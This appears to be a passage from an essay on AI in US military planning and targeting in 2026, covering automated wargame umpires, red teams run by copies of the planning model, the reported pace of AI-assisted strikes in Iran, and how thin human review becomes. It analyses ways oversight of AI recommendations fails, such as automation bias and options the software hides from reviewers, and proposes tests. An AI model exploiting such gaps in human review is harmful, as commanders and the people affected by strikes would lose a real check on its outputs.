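A model acting as umpire can rule on moves that nobody wrote rules for, such as a bribe to a bridge guard, but it may also repeat the same bad ruling in every game. If it always rules that engineers can build a crossing in an hour, the relief column will get through in every simulated game. Officers in Millennium Challenge could object to a ruling in public, but with an automated umpire, the overseer has to look for bad rulings, for instance by replaying the same position with a different umpire and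 checking whether the winner changes.

### An enemy built from the planner's own model

In late 2025 the US Air Force asked companies for wargame systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" and could play against each other, against people or alongside them. Discussing the plan on November 30, 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said that the tools that explore courses of action for the American side "apply equally well on the 'red' side" and that the Air Force definitely plans to use them for both (Losey 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

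A wargame in which a copy of the planning model plays the red side could share the weakness of a debate between two copies of the same Go program. Suppose the planning model overlooks one in five of the enemy's most dangerous replies. If a separate red team also overlooks one in five, and its oversights are unrelated to the planner's, both will miss only one in 25. If the red side is a copy with exactly the same blind spots, both will still miss one in five, and the wargame would increase confidence in the plan without revealing any of the replies the planner overlooked.

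The flaws a model misses when writing a plan and when attacking it are unlikely to overlap completely. It may catch some on the second pass, just as people find faults in their own drafts when they reread them as critics. Nobody appears to have measured the overlap for military planning, and the ring attack on KataGo is a reason not to assume that it is small.

Niewood recognizes part of the problem, saying that "adversaries may think differently than we do" and may follow different guardrails. The Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to understand how opponents might use AI. Niewood also suggested building personas of commanders and operators to represent the fog of war, which the service does not really know how to include in its games. Lamparth and colleagues' finding about pacifists and sociopaths suggests testing such personas before relying on them, ideally against records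 of what the real people did. Such records may be scarce for China, which, as Losey notes, has not recently fought a major regional conflict that the United States could observe.

An overseer can reduce the risk by giving the red side to a model from another developer, to human specialists on the enemy, or to a program trained to defeat the particular plan. Models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text, so the specialists are probably the most independent option, though also the slowest. Testing the plan under different assumptions about the enemy also helps. If the southern road is best only when the enemy stays in the north, the commander should know that before approving the plan.

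### What commanders review in 2026

The US military now uses AI in war more for targeting than for planning whole campaigns. Its main AI platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. A Pentagon official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

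In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises commanders clearly presented options "within seconds". It also states that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

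The announcement doesn't specify how long a commander will have to consider an option, but the reported pace of the Iran campaign gives a rough idea of the pressure. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the military used the AI model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also cite a book's report that the program has since reached 5,000 in a single day. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, about 2,000 targets struck within 96 hours. The last column of the table assumes that 20 teams divided the work evenly and worked without a break.

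| Reported pace | Average interval between targets | Time per target for each of 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 in 24 hours | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |

The true review times could be longer or shorter, because officers may have examined some targets months before the war and the number of teams is an assumption. Still, with five times as many targets, reviewers have a fifth of the time for each unless their number also grows.

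The reviewer's job also changes. SIGNAL Media reports that Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps create the decision, from one "on the loop", who makes some final decisions after the computer has made all the recommendations and ranked them by priority. The human on the loop can reject any listed option but may never see the ones the software left out. To judge the list, an overseer would need to see at least a sample of the discarded options.

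Supporters of military AI argue that doing without it is worse. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019 and favors using AI in selecting targets, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, accepts AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets but not AI that controls it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now heads Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

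Critics doubt that a final human decision provides much protection. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said on Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people tend to accept an AI system's recommendations without checking the evidence, a habit known as automation bias. Under the time pressure of war, human approval can become a formality. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress much the same in September.

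It can also be hard to find out afterward where a decision came from. In February an American strike hit an elementary school in Iran, killing at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. ABC 17 News reports that some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly to blame. Khlaaf said that the cause was still unclear and that outsiders cannot verify whether AI recommended a given target. A defense intelligence security official who was not part of the Agent Network program told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

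Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but argue that the Pentagon lacks the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. Its strategy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release. The Pentagon also missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. It expects Agent Network to undergo rigorous testing throughout its development and use.

A useful test would measure the reviewers as well as the software. An evaluator could insert plans with known errors, such as using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, into a training exercise and count how many the officers approve when reviewing at different speeds. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends something similar for officers' education, with simulated planning exercises and mandatory pauses for reflection to counter automation bias.

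Planted errors would mostly test whether officers notice that a plan cannot be carried out, and would reveal less about whether a feasible plan will achieve its purpose. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) concluded that AI had significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but that this had not led to strategic success. A targeting system can help a force reach thousands of targets, but commanders may still have to guess what the enemy will do after losing them.
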